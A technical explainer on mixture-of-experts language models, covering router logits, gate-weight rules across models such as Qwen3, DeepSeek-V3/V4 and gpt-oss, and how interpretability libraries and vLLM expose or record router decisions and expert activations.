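# Exposing Router Decisions and Expert Activations in Mixture-of-Experts Models

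## What is a mixture-of-experts layer, and what does an interface to a model's internals do?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model runs only a small part of its neural network on each token (a word or part of a word). Some of its layers contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. Most of the leading models with downloadable weights now have this design. Researchers who study the internals of language models usually use software that gives intermediate values the same names in every model. The usual names date from when most of those models had no experts.

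### The transformer layer

Most language models are transformers, or close relatives of them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers whose length is the model's hidden size, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A standard layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, which most code calls the MLP (for multilayer perceptron), then works on each token separately. Each part computes something from the token's vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream. Because layers add to it instead of overwriting it, a later layer can still use what a much earlier one added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every possible next token.

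In a common version of the feed-forward part, two matrices each turn the token's vector into a list of N numbers. The model applies a smooth nonlinear function called SiLU to the first list, multiplies the result by the second list element by element, and uses a third matrix to turn the product back into a vector of the hidden size. Each of the N positions is a neuron. In a dense model, which has no experts, every token passes through every neuron of every layer.

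### From one feed-forward network to many experts

An MoE layer leaves attention unchanged and splits the feed-forward part into many experts, each typically a feed-forward network like the one just described. *Tackling Multimodal Learning Challenges with Mixture-of-Expert* (2026), a survey, traces the idea to a 1991 proposal, which predates transformers. The design appeals to language model developers because they can add parameters, and with them capacity, without a matching rise in the computation each token needs.

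Write *h* for the token's vector as it enters the MoE layer. The basic computation, in the form that Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, give it, is

$$r = W h, \qquad T = \text{the } k \text{ experts with the highest } r_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

The router is the matrix *W*, with one row per expert. Multiplying it by *h* gives the router logits *r*, one raw score for each expert. The layer selects the *k* highest-scoring experts, and their identities *T* are the expert choices for this token. Each selected expert computes an expert output *E_i(h)*. The layer multiplies each output by a gate weight *g_i*, adds the results to get the combined output *y*, and passes *y* to the residual stream.

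In this version the gate weights come from a softmax, a function that turns the logits into positive numbers adding up to one. Take a toy layer with four experts, of which two run, and router logits of 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0. The softmax gives about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The first two experts run, and the combined output is 0.64 times the first expert's output plus 0.23 times the second's. (Models differ in the details; some rescale the two surviving weights so that they add up to one.)

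*Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) writes the same sum over all the experts, with a weight of zero for those the router did not select. The two versions are mathematically equal, but in the running program an unselected expert computes nothing, so it has no output for a researcher to read.

Many models add one or more shared experts, which run for every token without any selection. The layer then adds their output to the weighted sum:

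$$y = \sum_j S_j(h) + \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

Here *S_j* is the *j*-th shared expert. A shared expert can differ in size from the routed experts. In Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, it is 2,112 neurons wide, while each routed expert is 704 neurons wide, according to *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026). Some models have no shared experts. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 dropped the shared experts used in Qwen2.5-MoE, but the later Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has one again, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). When a model has shared experts, "the output of the MoE layer" can mean the sum with or without them.

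### The size of a real model, and how common the design is

Qwen3-30B-A3B is a convenient example because many studies of experts use it. It has 48 layers, each with 128 experts, 8 of which run for each token. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) gives its size as 30.5 billion parameters, with 3.3 billion active per token. The hidden size is 2,048, and each expert has 768 neurons.

These figures put about 95% of the model's parameters in its experts. Each expert has three matrices of 2,048 by 768, or about 4.7 million parameters, and the experts across all layers total about 29 billion. The router in each layer is a single matrix of 128 by 2,048, and all 48 routers together have fewer than 13 million parameters, about 0.04% of the model. Each token is routed to 8 experts in each of the 48 layers, for a total of 384 expert choices.

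Other open models vary the same few numbers:

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per MoE layer | Selected per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 32 | 4 | none |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | none |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 | 896 | 16 | 2 |

Nearly all of the strongest open models use mixture-of-experts layers. In late November 2026, 11 of the 12 models in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Open Source Models* activated only part of their parameters for each token. The exception was Qwen3.8 27B, one of Alibaba's smaller models. The top-ranked model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion were active. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* covers a wider range of models. Of the 93 designs from 2026 that it had described by late November, 71 use experts, and the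 largest dense model has 33 billion parameters. Dense models are now mostly small enough to fit on a single machine or a phone.

An MoE model doesn't have to have experts in every layer. Tencent's Hy4, for example, has one dense layer followed by 77 MoE layers, so software that requires a router in every layer would fail on the first.

### What an internals interface does

A language model computes millions of intermediate values as it runs, and the program normally discards nearly all of them. An internals interface is software that lets a researcher read or replace these values at named places in the model, called hook points. Reading a value means keeping a copy of it. Replacing a value, so that the rest of the model runs on the new one, is called an intervention. Researchers read values to see which ones accompany a behaviour, and intervene to test whether changing those values changes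 the behaviour.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) give a small example with Llama 3.1 8B, a dense model from Meta. They prompt it with "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer's feed-forward part to 10 at the last token. The model then continues with "lie" instead of "truth".

The experiment takes only a few lines of code because PyTorch, the library in which most open models run, supports hooks. A PyTorch model consists of nested modules, such as a layer, its attention part or a single matrix. A hook is a function that the researcher attaches to one module, and PyTorch calls it with the module's input or output every time the module runs. However, PyTorch does not standardize module names, so code written for one model can fail on another. For example, Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard collection of open model code, keeps the list of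 layers at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and at `model.model.layers` in LLaMA.

Worse, code can keep running but give wrong results. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a change in version 4.54 of Transformers, after which the layers of Qwen and Llama models returned a plain array of activations instead of a tuple, a Python container, with the activations as its first item. Researchers' code that asked for the first item still ran, but it now got only the activations for the first text in the batch, and many experiments silently went wrong. Dumas's library, nnterp, gives every model the same layout (`layers`, and within each layer `self_attn` and `mlp`) and accessors that hide such differences, so a researcher can write `model.layers_output[5]` for more than 50 model variants. When nnterp loads a model, it also tests that outputs have the expected shapes and that interventions change the result.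 These tests caught the 4.54 problem on the day it appeared.

### Reimplementing a model or wrapping it

Dumas describes the trade-off between two ways to build such an interface. Developers can write their own version of each model, with hook points wherever they want them. TransformerLens, long a standard tool for this research, worked this way. This keeps names consistent across models, but someone has to write and check an implementation for every new architecture. The new version can also differ numerically from the original, so a researcher may end up studying a slightly different model. Developers can instead wrap the original code and attach hooks from outside, as the NNsight library does. This preserves the model's exact behaviour and works with almost anything in the Hugging Face collection, but the researcher has to deal with that collection's inconsistent names and unannounced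 changes. nnterp tries to combine the advantages of both approaches by adding a thin layer of uniform names on top of NNsight.

By 2026 the argument had largely been settled in favor of wrapping, and in April TransformerLens itself switched to wrapping. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that adding new models had been the project's biggest pain point, because every architecture had to fit into one unified implementation, and support lagged behind the field. The new version keeps the Hugging Face code and needs one adapter per architecture. The adapter maps the original modules onto a small set of general components and registers uniform hook points, with names ending in `hook_in` and `hook_out`. Support rose from roughly two dozen model families at the 2.0 release to 48 architectures. The new version also leaves a model's weights unchanged unless the user asks, whereas the old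 one by default folded some operations together when loading a model to make analysis easier, which altered the weights.

Wrapping has a drawback that matters a good deal for MoE models. Hooks attach easily to the boundaries of modules, but much less easily to a value that exists only as a variable inside one. To reach attention probabilities, the weights by which a token mixes in information from other tokens, nnterp has to switch the model to a slower implementation of attention and refer to a variable by its name in the source code. Dumas warns that this may break whenever Hugging Face renames the variable, and some models do not support it at all. Expert computations have the same problem. Hugging Face's *Experts backends* explains that the library separates the code that runs the experts from the rest of the model so that users can swap in faster versions. A variable that one version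 computes may not exist in another.

### Running experiments on someone else's server

The other obstacle is size. An MoE model saves computation but does not save memory in the same proportion, because any token may need any expert and so all of them normally have to be loaded. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 5.6 terabytes, far more memory than most university laboratories have. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and found that such limits affected research even before models grew this large. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% still studied weak models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

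Their answer is remote access, in which the researcher sends the experiment to the model. NNsight is the part that runs on the researcher's computer. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a research service with funding from the US National Science Foundation, holds the models. In the design they describe, an experiment goes through these steps:

1. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code inside a marked block, naming the values to read and the values to replace. Nothing runs yet.
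2. NNsight records the code as an "intervention graph", a list of operations together with the points where they read from the model and write back to it. An experiment cannot use a later value to change an earlier one in the same run, because the graph would then contain a loop.
3. With the setting `remote=True`, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file.
4. The server runs the graph interleaved with a model that is already in memory and that other researchers are using too.
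5. The values the researcher marked with `.save()` travel back. Everything else stays on the server.

A researcher using NDIF never downloads the model. For now this is a convenience, since NDIF serves open models, including the MoE model gpt-oss-20b and the dense Llama 3.1 405B (National Deep Inference Fabric, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*). But the same arrangement could let outsiders study models whose owners keep the weights private. Policy researchers call this structured access, and *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight in these terms, as a way to probe a large model "without taking custody of the weights". A company with private weights would need tighter rules than NDIF does, because NNsight can read a model's parameters as well as its activations.

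### A name that fits only dense layers

All these tools rely on a short set of component names that apply to every model. Larson lists the general components of TransformerLens 3.0 as embedding, attention, MLP, normalization and blocks. The nnterp layout has a similar set. Dumas tested nnterp on several MoE models, but access to router logits was still listed as future work.

In a dense layer, every token goes through all of a single feed-forward network, so "MLP output" is a good name for everything that network contributes. In an MoE layer, the natural value to give that name is the experts' combined output. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this is a vector of 2,048 numbers per token, the same shape as in a dense model of the same hidden size, so code written for dense models will run on it without errors. But the vector doesn't identify which 8 experts produced it, out of about 1.4 trillion possible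 sets of 8. If it differs between two prompts, the same experts may have produced different outputs, or different experts may have run. Replacing the vector changes what the layer adds to the residual stream, but it doesn't change the routing in that layer or what the selected experts computed, because both steps have already happened.

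## Which quantities inside the layer could an interface expose?

An MoE layer computes ten quantities that an interface could plausibly expose, from the vector that enters the router to the residual stream after the layer. They are easy to define for one model, but models use different formulas and perform the steps in different orders, and programmers use different names. A "router score" of 0.6 therefore means different things in Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.

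### From the router input to the expert choices

The router input is the vector *h* that the router multiplies by its matrix. It usually differs from the residual stream, because most current models normalize the residual stream (rescale it to a standard size) before passing it to the router and the experts. In those models, a researcher who multiplies the unnormalized residual stream by the router's matrix will get the wrong logits.

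Router logits can be any positive or negative numbers, and most models apply a score function to them. With softmax, a higher score for one expert means lower scores for the rest. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), turns each logit *r* separately into a number between 0 and 1. Raising one expert's sigmoid score doesn't change the others, according to the Kempner Institute's *Routers*, which documents a training library. A score of 0.3 is therefore high under a softmax over 128 experts, where the average is below 0.01, but low under a sigmoid.

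The layer ranks the experts by their selection scores. In many models, these are the softmax or sigmoid scores themselves, which give the same ranking as the logits because both functions preserve order. Other models first add a bias to these scores, a stored number for each expert that evens out how many tokens the experts receive.

The ranking may also leave some experts out. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts in 8 groups. For each token, it keeps the 4 highest-scoring groups and selects 8 experts from them, according to MoE Competition's *DeepSeek MoE Routing Algorithm*. This is meant to limit traffic between machines. A group's score is the sum of its few highest expert scores, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the formula. An expert can therefore have one of the highest selection scores in the layer and still not run if the rest of its group scored poorly.

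The expert choices are the experts the router selects for each token. Their number, *k*, is normally fixed, but *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) also covers designs in which it varies from token to token, for example because the layer runs every expert above a threshold. An interface that always stores exactly *k* identities per token would not fit those models.

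### One set of logits, several sets of gate weights

Gate weights vary more between models than anything else in the layer. Suppose a layer runs two of its four experts and the router logits are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Softmax gives scores of 0.609, 0.224, 0.136 and 0.030, and the layer selects experts 1 and 2.

Some models use the two scores as they are, so the gate weights add up to only 0.834. Together AI's *MoE Router* warns that such weights can be very small when there are many experts. OLMo-core, the training library behind the Allen Institute for AI's open models, leaves the weights unnormalized by default (OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.nn.moe.router*). A user who wants normalization has to choose a type. One setting makes the weights add up to one, and another makes their squares add up to one, which in the example gives 0.939 and 0.345.

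Mixtral, an influential early open model from the French company Mistral, and Qwen3 both rescale the selected scores to add up to one. The gate weights become 0.731 and 0.269. OpenAI's gpt-oss models reverse the order: they select the experts with the highest logits first and apply softmax only to those. The result is the same, because the sum over all experts, written *Z* here, cancels out:

$$\frac{e^{r_i}/Z}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{r_j}/Z} = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j \in T} e^{r_j}}$$

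The order of softmax and top-k selection still matters to someone placing a hook. Qwen3-30B-A3B computes softmax scores for all 128 experts, so a hook can read them. gpt-oss computes softmax scores only for the experts it selects. Anyone who has the logits can compute scores for all the experts afterwards, but the model doesn't use them.

DeepSeek-V3 uses sigmoid scores, which in the example are 0.881, 0.731, 0.622 and 0.269. Suppose the third expert has a bias of +0.2. Its selection score rises to 0.822, so it displaces the second expert and the layer runs experts 1 and 3. The bias affects only which experts run. The gate weights come from the unbiased scores, rescaled to add up to one, so 0.881 and 0.622 become 0.586 and 0.414. A researcher who sees only the logits cannot tell why expert 3 ran instead of expert 2, which had the higher logit.

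The group restriction can undo the effect of the bias. If experts 1 and 2 form one group, experts 3 and 4 form another, and the layer may use only one group, it selects the first, whose total is 1.612 against 1.091 for the second. Experts 1 and 2 run after all, even though expert 3 has a higher selection score than expert 2.

The table shows each rule's output for the same four logits, before any further scaling. The last row is the rule used in DeepSeek-V4, the company's 2026 successor model.

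| Routing rule | Experts that run | Gate weights |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax over all experts, not rescaled | 1, 2 | 0.609, 0.224 |
| Softmax over all experts, rescaled (Mixtral, Qwen3) | 1, 2 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| Softmax over selected experts only (gpt-oss) | 1, 2 | 0.731, 0.269 |
| Sigmoid, no bias, rescaled | 1, 2 | 0.546, 0.454 |
| Sigmoid, bias of +0.2 on expert 3 (DeepSeek-V3, no group restriction) | 1, 3 | 0.586, 0.414 |
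| Square root of softplus, same bias (DeepSeek-V4) | 1, 3 | 0.596, 0.404 |

The label "DeepSeek-V3 style" does not specify a router precisely enough to fill in such a table, so the only safe reference for a recorded value is the code that produced it. The router that the Kempner Institute describes this way adds the bias to the logit, before the sigmoid, and computes the gate weights from the biased scores. With the same +0.2 bias, expert 3 reaches only 0.668 and does not displace expert 2. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3 itself with a softmax over all experts, which would give experts 1 and 3 weights of 0.609 and 0.136. DeepSeek's own equations contain neither variant.

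### What changed in 2026

GLM-5, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai, keeps the main features of DeepSeek-V3's rule. According to Oakland University's *Mixture of Experts (GLM-5)*, it scores experts with a sigmoid, uses a bias that affects only selection, and sends each token to 8 of 256 experts plus a shared expert.

DeepSeek-V4 departs from it further. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a new score function, the square root of softplus:

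$$s = \sqrt{\ln(1 + e^{r})}$$

Unlike a sigmoid score, this score has no upper limit. The example's four logits give scores of 1.458, 1.146, 0.987 and 0.560, so software that requires scores between 0 and 1 would treat the first two as errors. DeepSeek kept the selection bias but dropped the group restriction.

The larger change is that DeepSeek-V4 uses hash routing in its first three MoE layers. A fixed table assigns each token in the vocabulary to six experts, regardless of context. The router still computes logits in these layers, but they only set the gate weights (Hugging Face's documentation for its version of the model, *DeepSeek-V4*, has the details). Software that works out the expert choices by ranking the logits would return the wrong experts there without an error message.

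Many models also multiply the rescaled gate weights by a constant. Hugging Face's default for DeepSeek-V4 is 1.5, which would turn 0.596 and 0.404 into 0.895 and 0.605. The constant increases the routed experts' contribution relative to that of the shared expert, whose output the layer adds unscaled. The value can vary within one architecture. A small test configuration, *deepseek v4*, sets it to 2.5, so a tool should read each model's own value rather than rely on the library's default.

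FlashInfer, a library of GPU programs for running language models, can append DeepSeek-V4's shared expert to the list of expert choices as if the router had selected it. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 384 routed experts numbered from 0, the extra entry would have the number 384. Its weight is one divided by the scaling constant, so it becomes 1 when every weight is later multiplied by that constant. The inference program vLLM also checks whether it can run a shared expert as extra routed experts, which requires the two kinds to have matching shapes. If a list of expert choices includes the shared expert, usage counts based on it will show that expert running for every token.

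Biases can also depend on the type of input. An NVIDIA library includes a version of the DeepSeek-V4 router for images, with a separate visual bias. For that router, an interface that reports the bias of expert 12 would also need to specify the type of token.

### Inside the selected experts

An expert computes two lists of numbers from the token's vector and multiplies them element by element. Its "activations" could mean either list or their product. The product is usually of interest, because each of its elements sets how strongly one neuron contributes to the expert's output.

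Here too, the code may differ from the textbook formula. DeepSeek-V4 limits one list to values between −10 and 10 and caps the other at 10, which DeepSeek found to stabilize training. A value that a hook reads before this step may therefore differ from the one the expert uses. In Hugging Face's version of the model, a single matrix per expert holds the weights for both lists, so the first value a hook could catch is one list of twice the expected length.

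The expert output is the expert's result before the gate weight is applied, so two experts with outputs of equal length can contribute different amounts to the layer's output. In the Qwen3 version of the example, expert 1 would contribute 2.7 times as much as expert 2, because its gate weight is 2.7 times as large.

### Where the combined output begins and ends

It would be natural to assume that the combined output, at least, is the same thing everywhere. Du, Rossi and Hu (2026), in *RouteVerify*, had to settle the question for nine models, because they wanted to replace the routed experts' contribution in each and see how the model's judgment of a reasoning step changed. The models' own structure led them to several different boundaries:

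| Model | The value they replaced | What they left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-4.7-Flash | Routed sum, before the shared expert joins | Shared expert |
| Nemotron-3 Nano, Nemotron-3.5 Lightning | Routed sum, after a latent projection | Shared expert |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Routed sum, after normalization | Parallel dense branch |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | Routed sum, before it joins the residual stream | – |
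| Qwen3-30B-A3B, gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b | Output of the whole module | – |

Qwen3 and gpt-oss have no shared expert, so the module's output is the routed sum. In Qwen3.6, the module's output also includes a shared expert's contribution. A researcher who moves an experiment from Qwen3 to Qwen3.6 and still modifies the module's output through a hook will change that contribution too.

NVIDIA's Nemotron models also differ in that their experts work on vectors smaller than the hidden size. Matrices called latent projections map between the two sizes. Du and colleagues read the routed sum after the last of these matrices, `fc2_latent_proj`, which returns it to the hidden size. Before that point, an expert's output has the smaller size, so one cannot add it to the residual stream or compare the two directly.

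In Gemma 4 the routed experts run beside a dense feed-forward branch, which other work counts as the model's shared expert. The model normalizes the routed sum before combining the two branches, and Du and colleagues took the value after this normalization. Doubling all the gate weights doubles the sum, but the normalization rescales it, so the layer's result hardly changes and only the proportions between the weights matter. The contributions of single experts also no longer simply add up, because the rescaling depends on all of them together.

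### The residual stream after the layer

The last of the ten quantities is the residual stream after the layer adds its output. In most models this is one vector per token, and existing tools handle it well.

DeepSeek-V4 breaks this pattern as well. It carries four residual streams side by side, in a design called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. If *X* holds the four streams and *F* is the MoE layer, the update is

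$$X_{\text{new}} = B X + C \, F(A X)$$

*A* mixes the four streams into a single input for the layer, *C* distributes the layer's output across the streams, and *B* mixes the existing streams with one another. The model recomputes all three from the streams' current contents. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, the residual stream after a layer consists of four vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

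*How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) shows that researchers can still study such a model with standard tools. Its experiments used PyTorch and Transformers to record the streams at 86 places in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, one for the attention part and one for the MoE part of each of the 43 layers. But an interface that returns one residual vector per layer would have to choose one of the four streams, average them, or use the mixed input *AX*, and these options yield different vectors.

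### Which quantities follow from others

An interface does not have to store all ten quantities, because many follow from earlier ones:

| Quantity | Size per token | What it takes to compute it |
|---|---|---|
| Router input | hidden size | residual stream before the MoE layer, normalization weights |
| Router logits | one per expert | router input, router matrix |
| Scores | one per expert | router logits, score function |
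| Selection scores | one per expert | scores, bias |
| Expert choices | *k* identities | selection scores and any group rule; in hash layers, the token and the table |
| Gate weights | *k* numbers | scores, expert choices, normalization rule, scaling constant |
| Activations inside experts | *k* lists | router input, expert choices, expert weights |
| Expert outputs | *k* vectors | activations inside experts, expert weights |
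| Combined output | one vector | expert outputs, gate weights; with shared experts, their outputs too |
| Residual stream after the layer | one vector (four in DeepSeek-V4) | residual stream before the MoE layer, combined output including shared experts |

Repeating the routing steps takes little compute. In one layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, multiplying the router input by the router's matrix takes about 262,000 multiplications per token, while running the eight selected experts takes about 38 million. A researcher who has saved the router inputs and has the model's weights can therefore compute everything down to the gate weights later, with under 1% of the computation needed to run the experts. Rounding can change which experts are selected when two are nearly tied. The researcher can also run experts that the router did not select and see what they would have produced.

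Earlier quantities mostly can't be recovered from later ones. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the router reduces 2,048 numbers to 128 logits, so many different inputs share the same logits. Applying ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)) to a sigmoid score recovers its logit. Softmax scores determine the logits only up to a constant, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged. Rescaled gate weights retain even less information. In the Qwen3 version of the example, the ratio of 0.731 to 0.269 implies that the two logits differ by 1.0, but gives no information about the experts that did not run. In the DeepSeek-V3 version, the weights give only the ratio of the two sigmoid scores, not the difference between their logits.

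The combined output and the gate weights are not enough to recover the separate expert outputs, because countless sets of vectors have the same weighted sum. In an ordinary model, subtracting the residual stream before the MoE layer from the residual stream after it gives the combined output, including shared experts. This doesn't work in DeepSeek-V4, because *B* mixes the streams between those two points.

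All of this assumes that the researcher has the weights. If a company keeps them private, an outsider can still convert logits into scores with a formula. But computing logits from router inputs requires the router's matrix, and computing DeepSeek-V3's expert choices from logits requires the biases, so the server would have to return the logits and expert choices itself.

### What has to accompany a recorded value

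Variable names do not reliably indicate what a value is. NVIDIA's *core.transformer.moe.router* sets out a naming convention for the company's training library in which `scores` are the values after the score function and `probs` are the gate weights. In the Kempner Institute's code, `probs` are the softmax scores of all the experts. In the code that Together AI documents, `routing_weights` holds the scores of all experts, then the scores of the selected ones, then the rescaled gate weights, on three successive lines. Hugging Face gives the name `mlp.gate.weight` to the router's matrix, which contains no gate weights.

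Array shapes vary too. NVIDIA's training router returns an array with an entry for every expert, while its inference router returns entries for only the *k* selected experts, along with their identities, so code written for one router will misread the other's output.

A recorded value therefore needs metadata. Scores need the score function and the set of experts it covers. Expert choices need every expert's bias, any group rule, and a note on whether the layer uses the router or a fixed table. Gate weights need the normalization rule, the scaling constant, and a note on whether the constant has already been applied. The metadata for expert outputs should state whether the gate weight has already been applied, and the metadata for the combined output should state what that output includes.

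Much of this is already machine-readable. Hugging Face's configuration for DeepSeek-V4 has fields for the score function (`scoring_func`), normalization (`norm_topk_prob`), the scaling constant (`routed_scaling_factor`), the number of shared experts (`n_shared_experts`) and the type of each MoE layer (`mlp_layer_types`). The biases are stored with the model's weights, not in the configuration. Training keeps adjusting them, so two checkpoints of the same model can choose different experts from identical scores.

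Even the layer number can be ambiguous. GLM-4.7-Flash has 47 layers, but the first has no experts, so "layer 24" could mean the 24th layer or the 24th router. The Nemotron models have only 23 MoE layers among 52 blocks. Du and colleagues number layers by their position in the whole model, starting from zero. They had no standard field for the boundary of the combined output, so they defined it in a separate adapter for each architecture.

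## What do today's tools return?

Each of the main tools returns some of these ten quantities, but none returns all of them under names that work for every model. The research libraries TransformerLens, nnterp and NNsight give good access to an MoE layer's input and output, but little uniform access to what the layer computes between them. Hugging Face Transformers can return router logits through an option that its developers meant for training. The serving programs vLLM and SGLang, which run models for many users at once, return the expert choices and almost nothing else from inside the layer.

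### The research libraries

TransformerLens 3 has a component for MoE layers, `MoEBridge`, with hook points where a researcher can read or replace the layer's input and output vectors. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.moe module* notes that the original model code often returns "router scores" along with the layer's output. The component therefore has a hook for the scores too, which captures nothing if the model's code returns only the output.

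The component passes the pair on unchanged, so the scores could be logits in one model and softmax scores in another. The layer also returns them after its experts have run, which is too late to change the routing.

The older hook name `mlp.hook_pre` can mislead users because it refers to something different in MoE layers. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, which lists the standard hook names and shapes, gives it one number per neuron in a dense layer and has no entries for routers or experts. In the MoE component, `hook_pre` is another name for the layer's input. Code that reads `hook_pre` to study neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B would therefore get the layer's 2,048 input values.

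nnterp offers `mlps_input` and `mlps_output`, and a researcher can both read and set them. Dumas lists 26 model classes that work with the library, and seven of them are MoE models, including Mixtral, Qwen3-MoE and gpt-oss. Because the two names always give a single array, they drop the router scores when an MoE layer returns a pair.

The README for release 1.3.0 still shows no way to read router logits, and they aren't on its to-do list, where Dumas asks for help with gradients, vLLM support and the internals of attention (Dumas). For anything complex, Dumas advises users to work with NNsight directly.

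NNsight gives the widest access of the three, but it uses each model's own module names. In Qwen3-MoE the router is a separate module at `model.model.layers[i].mlp.gate`, so a researcher can read its output directly. JulianHJR's *routing_capture.py* does this with plain PyTorch hooks, saving the expert choices and gate weights for every token and moving them off the GPU immediately to save memory. NNsight can also replace the module's output. If the module outputs only logits, the layer then selects experts using the new values. If the module also selects the experts, the researcher has to replace the choices and gate weights too. The researcher has to read the model's code to know which case applies.

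### Router logits from Transformers

Many MoE models in Transformers accept the setting `output_router_logits=True`. The model then returns one array per MoE layer, with a row for each token and a column for each expert. Each array joins all the texts in a batch end to end, so a researcher has to separate the texts again.

The setting also makes the model compute an auxiliary loss, a penalty used in training to spread tokens across experts. This can cause errors when the model generates text. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Evalutation of expert router logits simultanous to generation*, a user of Microsoft's small Phi-tiny-MoE model tried to get the generated text, token scores and router logits in a single call. It crashed with a message that two arrays had different lengths, 32 and 30.

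Another forum member traced the crash to the loss function. During generation the model processes only the newest token, because it has stored what it needs from the earlier ones, so its 32 layers produce 32 rows of router logits. But the loss function also receives a mask that covers every token so far, and it infers the number of layers by dividing the number of rows by the number of tokens. The numbers fit a text of five tokens, because 32 divided by 5 rounds down to 6, so the function prepares 6 × 5 = 30 rows but receives 32. At four tokens the numbers happen to match (8 × 4 = 32), and the function returns a meaningless loss without any error. The forum member took the 30 to be the length of the text, but the prompt was just "Hello world!", and the function would have failed well before 30 tokens.

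Mixtral users had hit nearly the same error, and the maintainers told them that the option was for training. Hugging Face's documentation for several MoE models also says that router logits "should not be returned during inference".

The user worked around this by generating the text first and then running the model again with the setting on. In the posted code, the second run covers only the prompt, so getting logits for the generated text requires passing in the whole sequence. The second run may also route tokens to different experts than the first.

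The user's log also shows a more serious problem. The downloaded file stored the routers' matrices as `mlp.gate.weight`, but Transformers expected `mlp.router.weight`, so it filled the routers of all 32 layers with new, untrained values. The workaround ran without an error, but its logits came from these untrained routers. The forum reply recommends loading the model with Microsoft's own code, which uses the same names as the file.

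`output_router_logits` can't change the routing. In December 2025, qgallouedec found no way to force a model in Transformers to use given router logits and requested one in *Routing Replay for MoEs*. The developers first added this to the model code, then removed it. Transformers' *[Doc] MoE routing capture and replay recipe* replaces it with instructions for defining a modified router and having the library swap it in when loading the model. They also cover converting vLLM's recorded expert choices into the form that the modified router expects. This keeps the model code simple, but every research group has to maintain its own router. The Romanian edition of the manual, Hugging Face's *Monkey patching (funcție experimentală)*, labels the swapping method experimental.

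### Why serving programs record expert choices

Developers added a routing output to serving programs because reinforcement learning required it. In this kind of training, the model writes answers to practice problems, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Usually, a fast serving program such as vLLM generates the answers, and a separate training program recomputes each token's probability before updating the weights.

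The two programs should agree on these probabilities when they hold the same weights, but for MoE models they often don't. NVIDIA's *Router Replay* explains that two correct versions of a router can choose different experts for the same token. The probabilities then differ for a reason unrelated to learning. Developers avoid this by recording the expert choices during generation and making the training program use the same ones. They need to record only which experts were chosen, because the training program has the model's weights and can compute the gate weights itself.

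vLLM had no such output at first, and people who wanted routing data had to edit its code. Swift's *Router Replay (R2/R3)*, the manual of a training framework, requires version 0.14.0 or later for this purpose.

### What vLLM returns

vLLM's *Routed Experts Replay* documents the feature as of version 0.21. The operator starts the server with the option `--enable-return-routed-experts`, and every response then includes two arrays:

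- `prompt_routed_experts` covers the tokens of the prompt.
- `routed_experts` covers the tokens that the model generated.

The prompt and answer arrays both have the shape tokens × MoE layers × *k*, and each entry is an expert's ID, stored as a 16-bit integer. For a model with 40 MoE layers that selects 22 experts per token, a prompt of 100 tokens gives an array of 100 × 40 × 22, and an answer of 50 tokens gives one of 50 × 40 × 22. Together they hold 132,000 IDs, which take up 264 kilobytes before vLLM converts them to text for the response. The arrays are separate because a user can request several answers to one prompt. All the answers share the prompt's routing, so vLLM sends it once.

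vLLM records the choices while the model runs. It reserves a block of GPU memory in advance, and each MoE layer writes its choices there as soon as the router has made them. After each pass through the model, vLLM copies the block to ordinary memory while the GPU is already working on the next pass. When the request finishes, vLLM separates the prompt from the answer and discards entries for tokens that it had generated speculatively and then rejected.

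Ordinary Python hooks would not work well here because vLLM saves time by recording a sequence of GPU operations once (a CUDA graph) and replaying it without running the Python code again. A hook would run during the recording but not during the replays. For this reason, an earlier version of the feature, which used callbacks, could return old data. The fixed block of memory solves the problem because every replay writes to the same place.

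Some models also run on fused kernels, which are single GPU programs that do several steps at once without storing the values in between. For these models, FlashInfer's kernel has to write out the expert choices itself.

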